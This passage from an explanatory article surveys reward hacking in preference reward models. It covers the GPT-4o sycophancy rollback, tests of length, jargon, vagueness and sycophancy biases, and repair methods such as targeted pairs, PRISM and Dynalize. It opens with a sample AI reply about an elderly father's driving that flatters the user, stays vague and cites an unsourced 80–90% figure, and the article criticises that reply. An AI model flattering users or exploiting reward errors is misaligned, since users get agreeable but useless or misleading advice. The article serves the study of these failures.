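> It's clear how deeply you care about your father, and your instinct here is absolutely right. At 84, and increasingly forgetful, he has reached a stage at which driving raises profound questions of safety, dignity and family trust. You should act with confidence, while remaining open to his perspective and to the complexity of the situation. In cases like yours, there is an 80–90% likelihood that a thoughtful, balanced approach will lead to a better outcome for everyone. It may also be worth reviewing his medication, his finances and the safety of his home.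 In other words, the most important thing is to approach this with both firmness and compassion.

The response doesn't tell the daughter whether to take her father's keys, how to get his driving assessed or what to do if he refuses. It gives no source for the 80–90% figure. It would also suit a daughter who wanted her father to keep driving, because it endorses her instinct without stating what that instinct is. Yet an annotator might well prefer it to a brisk response that tells her to take the keys now.

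Contested values also make it harder to say what counts as hacking. If the trained policy always recommends taking the father's car keys, it may be exploiting an error in the reward model. Or the reward model may correctly predict that a slight majority of annotators favour safety, and optimisation has turned that majority into a fixed rule. Calling either outcome a failure requires a standard for how much the father's independence should count.

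### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of giving an independent judgement. Perez and colleagues (2023) and Sharma and colleagues (2024) published early studies of it in language models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn sycophancy from annotators who preferred agreeable responses.

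The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began fully withdrawing the update the next day.

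The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

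Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when evaluation and trial results are good.

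The user trial was poorly suited to catching this error. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no separate measurements of each change's effect, so the ratings' contribution is unknown.

### Testing five biases with counterfactual pairs

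Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they built counterfactual pairs of responses to 100 questions. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so both texts in each pair carried the side effects of machine rewriting.

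Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on a Skywork preference dataset. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was lowest for list formatting, at about 13%, and above 50%, or worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness. Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the human judgements.

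The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but evidently in different pairs. Language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

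Even a 54.4% share could be enough to explain a strong bias. A model that learned only this imbalance would give jargon an advantage of $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or 0.18 points. It would prefer the response with jargon in every pair that differs in nothing else, and policy training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the odds of that response over the other almost sixfold. The training pairs may not have caused the bias, though, since reward models also inherit preferences from their base models.

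To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so the new pair taught the model that the feature does not make a worse response better. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones and fine-tuned the reward models on them. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, but the change varied by feature:

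| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had already chosen flattering responses slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose such responses even less often. The measure counts a reward model as wrong whenever it rejects flattery that a majority of three people liked, but a developer might want the model to reject it.

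The repair also assumes that someone can identify which features are irrelevant to quality. Jargon in an answer about exercise is easy to classify, but sympathy for the daughter is harder because it may be flattery or part of good advice. Adding sympathy only to rejected responses would teach the reward model to penalize it in either case.

### Favourable results on benchmarks

He and colleagues train a language model, the explainer, to identify biases without a fixed list. It reads two scored responses and names the behaviours that earned the higher score. To check an explanation, another model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then use DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass. Even the best explainer passed both tests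 only 48% of the time, so its explanations are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

After identifying the six patterns from 50 response pairs, they had GPT-4o insert them into rejected responses and fine-tuned three reward models on the new pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of general preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, changed as follows:

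| Reward model | Before | After general pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Targeted pairs did best in every row, but the general pairs alone produced 60 to 71% of the improvement. The Skywork model's score on the benchmark's sycophancy questions also fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

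Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss instead of the pairs. (Their method is called PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM dataset.) In simplified form, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 k\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how alike the two responses are in features such as length, tone and sycophancy. When they are alike, those features can't explain the label, and the loss requires a wider gap between the scores. Within a training batch, $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and feature $j$, so the last term penalises scores that track any listed feature. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1, the extra margin was tiny compared with the 3 points that Meta used for strong preferences, and the correlation penalty probably accounted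 for most of the method's effect.

The method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a standard reward model built on a Llama model of the same size. On RM-Bench it had the highest average of the models compared, 71.0%, but in the hardest style condition it scored 46.9%, while another model scored 53.0%. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Choosing the features still requires judgement, and Ye and colleagues' list includes helpfulness, which few developers would consider a shortcut.

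He and colleagues measured how well reward models judge fixed sets of responses. Ye and colleagues also tested policies, some built by DPO and others by picking the best of eight responses. The policies based on their repaired reward model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those based on a standard reward model or on two other repaired ones. But best-of-8 sampling is weak optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.2, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. A reward model could do well under best-of-8 sampling and still have errors that a policy would exploit with more training.

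### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. To remove the reward model's known bias toward longer responses, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the score, with four runs for each setting.

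| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and its trivia accuracy fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

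Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model scores highly. A simpler mechanism may explain part of the result. Hedges and intermediate steps take up tokens, so a length penalty directly encourages the policy to drop them, whether or not the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

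They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias or overcorrected. They construct four cases with the same reward model and repair, where the test results are identical even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. The cases differ only in the starting policy, which changes the responses that the trained policy writes. To tell the cases apart, developers have to sample from the trained policies and measure both true quality and other features that might have shifted.

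Published repairs have had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues retested one, which adjusts finished scores for length, on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. With best-of-n sampling, some results were better than those of the unrepaired models and others were worse. The researchers also surveyed 30 papers on such repairs and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve showed improved policies but did not track other features.

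A length penalty might also favour moral advice that sides with the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, other users had decided that the poster was at fault. Responses that sided with the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, sycophancy did not measurably increase in the training experiment.

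Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on at least two starting policies and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy after optimisation. A developer can do that for the car keys question, but the full test also requires measuring the change in true quality, and there is no agreed way to measure that for this question.

### Retraining, and penalties that change during training

If a repaired reward model still has exploitable errors, a developer can collect examples of the new exploits and retrain the model on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

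Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair a reward model for clinical counselling by adding preference pairs that penalised known exploits. The model had been trained on about 30,000 pairs labelled from psychologists' annotations. They built the new pairs from responses in an earlier policy run whose exploits they had already catalogued. In each pair, the preferred response was high-scoring and had none of these exploits, while the rejected response had at least one. Adding about 15,000 such pairs barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new model, the policy's score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The exploits were mostly different from those in the first run.

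Their alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, with evidence from at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the policy's reward becomes

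$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on counselling and, separately, on creative writing. Outside benchmarks stood in for true quality:

| | Counselling: best point | Counselling: last step | Writing: best point | Writing: last step |
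|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the listed behaviours, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two. Training on whole conversations instead of single replies did not prevent the hacking either.

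About half of the late-stage gain in counselling came from the benchmark's measure of natural, unformulaic language, which is close to what many of the penalties target. The other four measures, including clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have biased the comparison, but the gain at the last step was slightly larger with a different judge. Stopping training at the best point would have achieved about three quarters of the last-step improvement in both tasks, but finding that point requires a trusted outside measure, which developers don't have for contested advice.

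Dynalize needs no such measure while it runs, but the language model that writes the penalties determines which behaviours are undesirable. Suppose a policy starts advising every worried daughter to talk to her father first. The model might penalise this as formulaic, penalise it as neglect of other road users, or accept it as sound advice. If it adds a penalty, the policy's balance between independence and safety will shift without a person choosing that change. People could review the penalties before they take effect, since the counselling run produced only 20.
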